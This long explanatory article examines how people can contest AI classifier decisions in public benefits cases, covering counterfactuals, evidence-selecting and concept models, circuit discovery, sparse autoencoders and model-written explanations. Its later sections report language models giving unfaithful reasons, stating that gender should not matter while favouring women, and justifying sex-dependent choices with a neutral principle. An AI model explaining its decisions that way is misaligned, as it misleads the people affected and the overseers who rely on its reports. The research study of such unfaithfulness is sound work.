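People usually spot a suspicious decision by checking its explanation against common sense. In one credit dataset, Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant whom a decision tree rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone more creditworthy, but this does not show that the rejection was wrong, since the tree might have been wrong to accept the larger loan.

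Their first theorem shows that if two cases are so similar that they deserve the same decision, and the model decides them differently, then it makes a wrong decision somewhere in the neighbourhood. The wrong decision need not be the one in dispute. For example, let the true probability be $p(x)=x$ and the approval threshold 0.5, and let the model estimate $2x$ for $x$ below 0.5 and $2-2x$ from 0.5 upwards. Someone at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is wrongly approved.

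Two more theorems establish similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a rule, called an anchor, sufficient to fix the model's output near a case. If LIME gives a feature a weight in the wrong direction and fits the model closely enough, the model's probability is wrong for some nearby case, though its decisions may all still be right. If an anchor conflicts with a sound reason for the opposite outcome, and the two overlap enough, the model decides some nearby case wrongly.

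The synonym in the table is an example of the first theorem. A letter that says "surgery" and a letter that says "operation" state the same facts, but the classifier decides them differently, so it must be wrong about one of them. The claimant cannot tell which one from this comparison.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. It distinguishes evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review, and requires only the latter. By that standard, showing that the outcome changes when a word in the person's letter is replaced with a synonym could justify a review. An official would then read the letter, which nobody did for the original decision.

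### When correcting the data reverses the outcome

Freiesleben and colleagues' result on wrong data gives an appellant much firmer ground. If the model is epistemically correct, so that $\hat{d}=d$, and the person proves that her true data are $x$ instead of $\tilde{x}$, then

$$\hat{d}(x)\neq\hat{d}(\tilde{x})\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\hat{d}(\tilde{x})\neq d(x)$$

The proof takes one step, which replaces $\hat{d}(x)$ with $d(x)$ on the left. If the agency's text recognition misread "cannot stand" as "can stand", and version 3.2 gives the corrected letter a score of 0.57, then the refusal is epistemically contestable.

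It is a strong assumption that the model is correct, but the agency can't easily dispute it. If the agency stands by the model, the corrected letter passes, and if it rejects the model, its refusal has no support unless an official had independent grounds, which Caseworker 17 did not.

To use this argument, the claimant needs to see the data the model received, including the extracted text, and someone has to run the model on the corrected version. Freiesleben and colleagues call it what-if access when a person may test a limited number of inputs of her choice. If the corrected letter scored only 0.45, the theorem would not apply, although the agency would still have based its decision on a misreading.

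An accurate record of the inputs can therefore help an appellant more than an attribution. Highlights might reveal the misreading if they marked "can stand", but not that the software had cut off a second page, because the model cannot score words it did not receive. Anyone comparing the stored tokens with the letter would notice the missing page.

Huang and Grote give the example of a bank that refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it happened to include that ratio. Asking her to confirm the whole record would catch this error and any other. Checking a two-page letter is easy, but Wachter and colleagues point out that some people would have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual can then help them decide what to check first.

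### When the data are right and the rule is wrong

A model can produce a wrong result from a correct record. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Even if his test results were recorded correctly, rejecting him because of them could be unlawful. To contest the rejection, he needs to know that a better result would have got him an interview. He also has to show that his illness caused the poor result and that it did not matter for the job.

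If the regulation requires the agency to disregard the warehouse worker's short attempt to return to work, the useful evidence is her score of 0.53 with the sentence about that attempt removed. The score suggests that the outcome depended on the attempt. This does not prove that she meets the conditions, but it is a good reason to decide the claim again.

An applicant can only use a counterfactual to contest a decision if someone gives her the right one. The agency could truthfully tell her that a medical certificate would have changed the result and never mention that her part-time work also counted against her. Huang and Grote warn of such "explanation hacking", in which a decision-maker picks the true explanation that suits it best. They argue that a person should be able to rely on any counterfactual involving a forbidden factor, even if a smaller change would also have changed the outcome.

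A test for discrimination has to change forbidden factors together as well as one at a time. A black woman who was rejected might have got an interview as a white man, but not as a white woman or a black man, so testing race and sex separately would miss the discrimination. Checking every combination takes a lot of computation, because each further factor roughly doubles the number to test.

A rule that is sound for most people can also be wrong for one. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" shows him which pattern the model applied, but he needs medical knowledge to see why that pattern does not fit him.

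Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for information, like his diagnosis, that the model did not consider and that would reverse the decision. They prove that with ideal models, using more evidence does not increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. This guarantee holds for the unweighted number of errors at a threshold of 0.5, and at other thresholds for errors weighted by the relative severity that the threshold implies. The agency usually has no model that includes the new fact, so a person has to assess it.

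### When equally good models disagree

A claimant may also be able to show that the outcome depended on which of several equally good models the agency happened to deploy. Freiesleben and colleagues consider models that come from the same training process and differ only in reasonable choices, including arbitrary ones such as the random seed. If the data on file are correct, the probability that a randomly drawn model decides the case wrongly is

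$$\Pr(\hat{d}(x)\neq d(x))\;\geq\;\min\bigl\{\Pr(\hat{d}(x)=1),\,\Pr(\hat{d}(x)=0)\bigr\}$$

Suppose the agency trains 100 versions of its classifier, and 70 refuse the warehouse worker's claim while 30 grant it. At least 30 versions are wrong, because 30 are wrong if the claim should be refused and 70 are wrong if it should be granted. The training process therefore has an error rate of at least about 30% on her letter, however accurate the versions are on average.

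The bound describes the process, not the one model that the agency deployed, so it does not mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100 models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could all have learned the same mistake from past decisions. A small set of models also tends to understate the disagreement, and an agency that chose the set after seeing her case could pick models that agree. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want agencies to draw the models at random, independently of the person's data.

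They count such disagreement among the grounds that can warrant a reversal. Reversal seems too strong if 2 models in 100 disagree, and even a 70 to 30 split doesn't show which side is right. Disagreement is a better ground for review, because an agency that knows its software could easily have decided the other way has little excuse for confirming the refusal in six seconds.

### Letting the claimant ask the questions

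Because no single counterfactual suits every ground of challenge, Huang and Grote propose that people should be able to test several of their own on the model. This would make it harder for the agency to choose only convenient explanations, and it would let claimants use facts that only they know. The number of tests would have to be limited, since the results can reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model. People could also learn which phrases raise the score, and those with good advice would probably benefit most.

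The warehouse worker could first compare the extracted text with her letter without using any of her questions. She might then ask what the score would be without the part-time work, and what it would be if the work were kept but a sentence added that it lasted only three weeks. To think of either question, she would have to know that the regulation disregards short attempts at work. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving claimants a caseworker, but this person would need legal, medical and statistical knowledge that an ordinary benefits caseworker does not have.

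## Classifiers built so that their evidence can be read

The warehouse worker would have less need to test changes to her letter if she could see which passages or facts decided her claim. Several designs aim to make this possible by restricting the classifier in advance. The table also includes trained masks, which look like such a restriction but let the classifier use the whole text.

| Design | Input | Output | Guarantee |
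|---|---|---|---|
| Select-then-classify model | The whole text | A category and the selected passages | The final step uses only the selected passages |
| Trained mask | The whole text | A category and highlighted passages | None: the highlights only describe the classifier |
| Concept model | The whole text | Named facts, then a category | The text affects the category only through the scores for those facts |
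| Linear or additive model, or written rule | Data fields | A category and each field's contribution, or the rule that applied | Anyone can check the whole calculation |

### Deciding only from selected passages

The basic select-then-classify model has two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks each token 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). A predictor then receives only the kept tokens and chooses the category. Training rewards the pair for correct categories and for short, unbroken selections. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the main advantage as a guarantee that unselected text contributes nothing to the prediction. Word scores computed after the prediction cannot provide this guarantee.

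However, the selector processes the full text, so its choice of tokens can encode the answer. In one beer review, the selector kept only a full stop. If it keeps a full stop for positive reviews and something else for negative ones, the predictor learns that a full stop means "positive". The guarantee still holds, but the selected text does not explain why the review is positive.

To test how easily this happens, Liu and colleagues trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review without regard to accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments still reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns, and it did much worse on new reviews. To prevent this, they add an attacker network that selects fragments that push the predictor towards a wrong category,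 and they train the predictor to treat those fragments as uninformative.

Classifiers that select their evidence are also usually somewhat less accurate than ordinary ones. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) compared several such models with an ordinary transformer classifier using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On film reviews, the ordinary classifier scored 0.965 and the models that select evidence scored 0.930 to 0.955. On scientific abstracts, a harder task with ten categories, the ordinary classifier scored 0.776 and the others 0.618 to 0.753.

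### MIL-BERT step by step

Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, select whole excerpts instead of single tokens. The name refers to multiple instance learning, in which a collection counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive, as when one patch of a tissue slide shows cancer. In its basic version, the software:

1. cuts the text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, with a new one starting every 64 tokens;
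2. runs RoBERTa on each excerpt separately to turn it into one list of numbers;
3. uses a single linear layer to give every excerpt a score for each category;
4. keeps the highest-scoring excerpt for each category and uses its score as the category's score;
5. compares the categories' scores.

If the warehouse worker's letter has 400 tokens, this produces four excerpts. The scores here are invented.

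| Excerpt | "Conditions met" | "Conditions not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–256 (back operation) | **0.61** | 0.20 |
| Tokens 65–320 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Tokens 129–384 (part-time work) | 0.15 | **1.10** |
| Tokens 193–400 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Softmax turns 0.61 and 1.10 into 0.38 and 0.62, the same result as before. Cadigan and colleagues guarantee that the selected excerpts have the most influence on the decision. Replacing a word elsewhere in the letter can change the score only if it causes another excerpt to be selected. There is also little room for the choice of excerpts to encode the answer, because the same layer selects and scores them, and the network processes each excerpt separately.

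For a letter this short, though, the guarantee is of almost no use, because the two winning excerpts cover 384 of the 400 tokens and the caseworker would still have to read nearly everything. Shorter excerpts would leave less to read, with some loss of accuracy. When Cadigan and colleagues halved the excerpt length on a set of newsgroup messages, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 84.4%.

The method is more useful for long case files. During training, the software first finds the winning excerpts without storing the intermediate numbers, then processes only those excerpts again and learns from them. This saves enough memory to train on texts of almost 900,000 tokens.

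MIL-BERT set new records for detecting political bias in news sources, assigning trigger warnings to stories, and two of four tasks in profiling authors from their tweets. On four standard sets of long documents, it beat the other methods only on newsgroup messages. It roughly matched plain BERT on partisan news and book summaries but scored 69.2 on EU legislation, against BERT's 73.1. Cadigan and colleagues think it works best when a single passage is enough to classify a document. That fits a search for messages that mention a risk of harm. But entitlement to a benefit usually depends on several conditions at once, and MIL-BERT has no step that combines a medical fact in one excerpt with a date in another.

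### Masks that only describe the classifier

In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) train a separate network to highlight continuous passages, while the already trained classifier's weights stay fixed. Despite the title, the classifier makes its decision from the whole input and does not depend on the highlights.

The highlighting network gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies the token's embedding by that value. Training has four aims: the classifier should still predict the right category from the masked text, its prediction should be uncertain when it receives only the remainder, the mask should be neither too large nor too small, and neighbouring tokens should get similar values.

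Berman and colleagues tested this on DNA sequences and left ordinary text for future work. The classifier identified the broadest biological group with 99.1% accuracy from full sequences and 98.4% from masked ones. Reversing the mask lowered accuracy to 46.7%. But the mask values averaged 0.73, so most of the sequence was still visible to the classifier. When the researchers rounded the values to 0 or 1, which is closer to what a reader sees as highlighted or not, accuracy on masked sequences fell to 76.4%, so the dimmed tokens had evidently still been contributing.

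Brinner and Zarrieß apply a similar idea to text, using one transformer to produce both the category and the mask. They train its classification on the full text, so they expected no loss of accuracy and found none (0.777 against 0.776 on the abstracts). Deleting the highlighted words lowered the predicted probability more than deleting the words chosen by any other method they tested, including Shapley values. This test favours their mask because they trained it to do almost exactly that. A public body could use either method to find passages worth checking, but it could not promise a claimant that the unhighlighted text played no part.

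### Named facts and a readable rule

A concept model first predicts a set of named facts and then computes the category from them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, write this as $y=f(g(x))$, where $g$ is a neural network that turns the text $x$ into concept scores and $f$ is a simple, usually linear, rule. In an invented example for the benefits agency, the network predicts the answers to five yes-or-no questions about the letter, and the rule adds up points for those answers to determine the category.

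| Named fact | Network's answer | Points if "yes" | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | −1.0 |
| Limit on standing described | yes | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Medical certificate attached | no | +1.5 | 0 |
| Paid work since the operation | yes | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Work soon given up for health reasons | no | +1.0 | 0 |
| Deadline missed | no | −3.0 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.5 |

A total of −0.5 corresponds to a score of 0.38. But the fourth answer about the letter is wrong, since the warehouse worker wrote that she had to give up the work after a few weeks. A caseworker who notices this can change the answer to "yes" without understanding the network. This raises the total to +0.5 and the score to 0.62, which is enough to pass.

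People are more likely to benefit from such corrections if the facts are clear-cut. Bogani and colleagues asked members of the public to classify emails as legitimate or fraudulent using six concepts, such as "time pressure". Participants changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but emails were not classified more accurately when they made a change. When the task was to tell two sparrow species apart in pictures, using visible features such as a striped chest, accuracy was 88% when participants changed something and 79% when they did not. The concept "certificate attached" is closer to a striped chest than to time pressure in how clear-cut it is.

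Requiring a classifier to use readable concepts can reduce its measured accuracy only slightly. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.708 for detecting toxic comments, compared with 0.716 for the same type of transformer without concepts. The loss was larger for recognising emotions, especially rare ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) sorted news by topic with about 94 concepts and came within 0.2 percentage points of the model it imitated.

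Neither result applies directly to a list of facts drawn up by lawyers. Ranjbar and colleagues let the network learn its own concepts and named them afterwards, and some of the names were vague or misleading. Concepts fixed in advance leave out more information. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), on hate speech, describes some loss as inevitable with such concepts. For a benefits agency, part of that loss would be welcome, because a claimant's tone and the clinic's letterhead should not affect the outcome.

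### What a concept score can hide

The guarantee also depends on each concept score carrying only the information its name suggests. If the agency passes the network's exact scores to the rule instead of yes-or-no answers, the network could learn to give "deadline missed" a score of 0.03 for letters from one clinic and 0.01 for all others. The rule could then use that difference. Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that it is weaker with yes-or-no concepts but still occurs.

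A network can also recognise a concept from the wrong evidence. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied models that identify 200 bird species from features such as beak shape. A classifier given only the human annotations of these features identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while reported accuracies for common concept models exceed 70%. In one type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird hardly changed the concept's score. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict limit on the accuracy these features allow, and results for pictures may not hold for letters. But a network could infer "certificate attached" from a doctor's formal phrasing when there is no certificate.

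*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that experts often explain their own reasoning only partially. This argument is reasonable when the list of concepts is incomplete and accuracy is the main goal. It is less convincing for a benefit claim, because the information outside the named concepts may be something the agency must legally ignore.

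Even without leakage, neither selected passages nor named facts show how the network processed the text. Cadigan and colleagues had to go back to integrated gradients to find out why MIL-BERT had scored one excerpt as left-leaning, and the method highlighted the phrase "fossil fuel industry". The concept model's output likewise doesn't show why it was "no" on whether the work was soon given up, but a caseworker can check that claim about the letter by reading one sentence.

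### Letting the statute supply the rule

The points in the table would come from past decisions, which may not match the law. After the correction, the warehouse worker passes without a medical certificate. If the regulation requires one, that is an error, however well the points fit earlier cases. The agency can avoid this error by writing the rule itself. For example, it could require that the letter describe a limit on standing, that a certificate be attached, that the deadline was met, and that there was either no paid work or only a short failed attempt. Under this rule, her claim fails because it lacks a certificate, which she can supply.

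Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, built such a system for a provision of Dutch bankruptcy law that lets an insolvency practitioner undo transactions that harmed creditors. An example is a director's sale of the company car to himself months before the bankruptcy. Language models extract dates and answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the transaction was voluntary, and attach a written explanation to each answer. For terms that courts have had to interpret, the models also receive passages from earlier judgments. A hand-written program then applies the statute.

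To write the program, the team had to settle details that the statute leaves open, such as which date falls one year before 29 February. On ten test cases, the system did reasonably well on most criteria but did poorly on whether the parties knew that creditors would suffer. Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the weakness is informative because what someone knew is much harder to read from a file than whether a payment took place.

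An agency can also use written rules to check a decision after making it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) turns the eligibility rules for California's food benefits into formal logic and compares them with the explanations given in 50 contested cases. The software identifies the provision that an explanation conflicts with. A conflict shows that the stated justification fails, but the claimant may still have been ineligible for the benefit.

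### The case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some inputs, since one that matched it everywhere would amount to the model itself. She also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate. In her example, three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending.

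Linear models are one option. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each field its own curve:

$$s=b+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_k(x_k)$$

For example, the curve for weekly working hours could stay flat up to four hours and then fall. An official can look at each curve, and the values from the curves add up exactly to the total. If two fields change each other's effect, as "no" and "evidence" do, the modeller has to add a separate term for the pair.

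Rudin's claim about accuracy applied to data with meaningful fields, which letters lack. In Beskorovainyi's test on citizen appeals, the better linear model was less accurate than BERT, and it used 5,000 word features, which few officials would read through. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine relies on treatments that work for unknown reasons, so proven accuracy can matter more than an explanation. The comparison with medicine is weaker for benefits, because an authority has to justify a refusal to the person it refuses, and the labels for measuring accuracy are often the authority's own past decisions.

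If a claim arrives as a form with dates, income and a box for the certificate, the agency should start with a written rule, or with an additive model if the task is a prediction that no statute defines. Anyone can check these calculations, so the agency should replace them with a transformer only if it shows that the transformer does clearly better on its own cases. For routing letters, a transformer's extra accuracy may be worthwhile, because staff can forward a misdirected letter. If entitlement depends on free text, the transformer can propose answers to the factual questions, but a caseworker should check them against the letter before the agency applies the written rule.

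## Looking inside the network and asking models to explain themselves

An agency that already uses an ordinary transformer classifier would have to replace it to get a readable design. If the agency keeps it, specialists can try to trace how the network arrived at the warehouse worker's score, an approach researchers call mechanistic interpretability, or a language model can write an explanation in plain English.

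### Finding a circuit

Circuit discovery treats the network as a graph. The nodes are the feed-forward networks and the attention heads, which are the parallel attention steps in each layer. An edge links two nodes if one uses the other's output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that is enough to reproduce one behaviour of the whole network.

The behaviour is a difference between two inputs. Suppose the warehouse worker's letter scores 0.38, but 0.53 when a neutral sentence replaces the one about part-time work. To find the circuit behind this difference of 0.15, an analyst:

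1. runs the model on both letters and stores the numbers that pass along every edge;
2. runs the original letter again, but disables one edge by giving it the numbers from the neutral letter;
3. records how much the score changes, and repeats this for the other edges;
4. removes the edges that made the least difference;
5. runs the original letter through the remaining circuit, with all the removed edges disabled.

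Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a common measure of success, again called faithfulness. If $M_G$ is the full network's score, $M_C$ the circuit's score, $x_1$ the original letter and $x_0$ the neutral one, it is

$$\Phi=\frac{M_C(x_1)-M_C(x_0)}{M_G(x_1)-M_G(x_0)}$$

A circuit that gives the original letter 0.41 has a faithfulness of (0.41 − 0.53)/(0.38 − 0.53) = 0.8, which means it reproduces 80% of the difference.

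Testing edges one at a time is slow. GPT-2 small, a text generator with as many layers and attention heads as the smaller BERT, has 32,491 edges if the graph separates queries, keys and values. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once.

A network's behaviour may have more than one valid explanation. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied small networks trained on a simple logical function. They found many circuits that computed it perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. The circuit found can also depend on phrasing. Wu and colleagues found that the circuits GPT-2 small uses to match verbs to subjects fell into two groups depending on the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. Claimants can describe a bad back in many ways, so a circuit found on one set of letters may not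 apply to the next.

### Fifteen thousand analyses of one model

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic in their technical documentation, and a circuit looks like good evidence for such a description. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether competent analysts using the same software on the same model would file compatible descriptions. The model, GPT-2 small, had to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right answer is "Anna".

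An analyst has to make seven choices. Mahale took every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to score the edges | 7 |
| How to disable an edge | 7 |
| Which altered text supplies the replacement numbers | 4 |
| How to measure the circuit's quality | 4 |
| Which quality threshold sets the circuit's size | 3 |
| How to word the prompts | 2 |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 |

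Two of the ways to disable an edge don't use an altered text, so there were 18,480 combinations. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of which layers the behaviour mainly depended on and how many components were involved.

These statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$, the share of pairs that differ is

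$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Nine different statements occurred, so $F$ could not have been much higher than 89%. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and spread it over many components. The second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers and in only a few components. An authority that received both would have two contradictory accounts of the same model. The median overlap between two circuits was only 4% of their edges.

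Mahale also generated statements for people affected by a decision, each beginning with the part of the input that the circuit relied on. Even in the coarsest version, which had only two possible statements, the statements differed in 39.5% of pairs.

He proposes a criterion for when such evidence is "filable", or fit to submit:

$$\pi^*\geq 1-\alpha$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the share of defensible analyses that give the most common statement, and $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the authority tolerates. If it tolerates 20%, the most common statement needs a share of at least 80%. The main statements reached 41.1%, and the coarsest ones for affected people reached 72.9%. An advantage of this test is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. The provider has to list the defensible options and report how many agree.

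A regulator could try to reduce the disagreement by prescribing some of the seven choices. Prescribing the most influential one, the quality measure, only lowers the disagreement to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered.

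The circuits do contain some information. At a fixed size, statements from discovered circuits differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen sets of edges. Without this control for size, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, because very large random sets include every component and so all produce the same statement.

Different circuits could still be equally good descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, varying how common the words were. The circuits looked different, but in all except the smallest model, a core shared by most of them achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale's circuits don't fit this explanation. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, hardly more than their accuracy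 would produce by chance. The two results are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale mainly changed the method. His case is closer to a dispute before a tribunal, where the other side's expert would choose her own settings.

The 73.2% comes from one task on GPT-2 small, which is not an administrative classifier, so it should not be read as an error rate for public systems. Mahale had planned to repeat the work on a second small model but had not yet done so. The figure also gives every surviving combination equal weight, although analysts probably favour a few common settings. One of the four quality measures accounts for more than half of the surviving circuits. A provider that wants to rely on a circuit should calculate the figure for its own system.

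### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

A circuit shows which components matter, but not what the numbers passing between them represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to make those numbers readable. It learns a long list of directions $d_j$, called features, and approximates each activation $x$ as a sum of a few of them by minimising

$$\Bigl\|x-\sum_j z_jd_j\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

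The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

In the two-unit layer described earlier, difficulty standing was (1, 0), paid work was (0, 1) and a doctor's note was (0.7, 0.7). A letter about difficulty standing and paid work gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with these three features could reconstruct (1, 1) from the two correct features, at a penalty of 2λ, or as 1.43 times "doctor's note", at a penalty of 1.43λ. The lower penalty would favour the doctor's note, which the letter doesn't mention. Such coincidences are less likely with 768 numbers than with two, but a good reconstruction still doesn't prove that the features are right.

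*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two tests, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variation. On a real language model, autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The tests are also unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against two standard quality measures, both of which could fall as training continued. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) found that adding sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on simpler classification methods.

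In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Other researchers are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) found that many features of small autoencoders reappear in all the larger ones. They used embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and are therefore closer to classifiers than chatbots are. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behaviour, but reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax.

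*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to translate activations into English and back. Anthropic used these models to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that single neurons are readable enough to study directly. If that holds for an agency's classifier, an auditor might not need a second network to interpret it.

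An agency's auditor could use any of these methods to look for leads. If a feature seems to respond to one clinic's letterhead, the auditor can rerun letters through the classifier with and without the letterhead. The result is valid even if the feature was mislabeled.

### Putting attribution scores into words

Caseworkers can't be expected to read circuits or features, so some developers have a language model write the explanation. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that combines BERT and RoBERTa to classify documents as sensitive or non-sensitive. On 16,000 diplomatic cables, its core classifier was 90.7% accurate, compared with 89.1% for BERT alone.

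After the classifier assigns a category, the software collects indicative keywords, LIME scores and SHAP scores. It passes this evidence, the document and the category to Phi-3-mini, a small language model, which writes a justification. Phi-3-mini cannot change the category, and it receives none of the classifier's internal numbers.

The written explanation can't be more accurate than the scores it is based on. SHAP gives "evidence" a score of zero in "no evidence", so even an accurate write-up would wrongly suggest that the word played no part. Phi-3-mini also receives the whole document, so it could add a plausible reason that had no influence on the classifier. It writes a justification for whatever category it receives, so it would have justified the wrong category for each of the 1,484 cables that the core classifier got wrong, often with high confidence, at its default threshold.

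Zainab and colleagues demonstrated the explanations on ten documents but did not measure whether they were faithful or useful. They advise readers to treat the explanations as "diagnostic aids rather than a causal account". An agency that put them in a decision letter without that warning would be claiming more for them than the developers do.

### When the language model makes the decision

An agency could also have a large language model classify the letter and write its own reasons. Those reasons can influence the category only if the model writes them first, because they then become part of the text from which it produces the category. In either order, the model may leave out something that affected the category. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about that process.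 Asking for an explanation can also make the predictions less accurate, so the agency needs to log the exact prompt.

Researchers often test such reasons by planting a hint in the question, for example that the user favours a certain answer, and checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) did this with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer. One automated judge rated 69.7% of the outputs faithful, while another method put the figure at 82.6%. The two differed by 43 percentage points on hints that invited the model to flatter the user, so a single faithfulness percentage is of little use without the judging method. The models also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in the answer text, so an agency that stores only the answer would lose the more informative part.

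A model's written reasons can also leave out improper influences that are already in the case file, without anyone planting a hint. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had language models choose between immigration applicants. The models wrote that gender should not influence the decision, but their choices showed a slight preference for women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for such unstated influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The software changes one factor at a time, tests statistically whether the yes-or-no decisions shift, and discards factors that the model mentions in its reasoning.

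The best evidence in favour of model-written reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will decide similar cases. Eighteen language models answered yes-or-no questions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five language models, several of them among the eighteen, then predicted each model's answer for a second profile that differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

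$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the accuracy of the predictions from 80% to 86%, for example, the NSG is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the models' NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide, though even the best left most wrong predictions uncorrected.

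Another capable model's explanations could have provided most of that information. When the researchers replaced the GPT-5 models' explanations with those of unrelated models that had given the same answer, the figure fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The other model families showed smaller differences. Mayne and colleagues reasonably take the advantage of self-explanations as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

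Between 5 and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. A benefits model's explanation would be misleading in the same way if the model refused a woman's claim for lack of a certificate but granted an identical claim from a man.

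Newer models have since replaced those in this experiment, and language models, not caseworkers or claimants, made the predictions. The measure is also an average, so an agency can use it to compare two systems but not to assure the warehouse worker that the reasons in her letter are faithful.

### Who could use these methods

| Method | Who could use it now | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | A specialist auditor with the model's weights | Finding parts of the network to investigate |
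| Sparse autoencoders | A developer with interpretability specialists | Finding unwanted cues, such as a letterhead |
| Attribution scores put into words | A developer | Finding bugs |
| Reasons written by the deciding model | A developer or auditor who can run altered cases | Predicting decisions and finding unmentioned influences |

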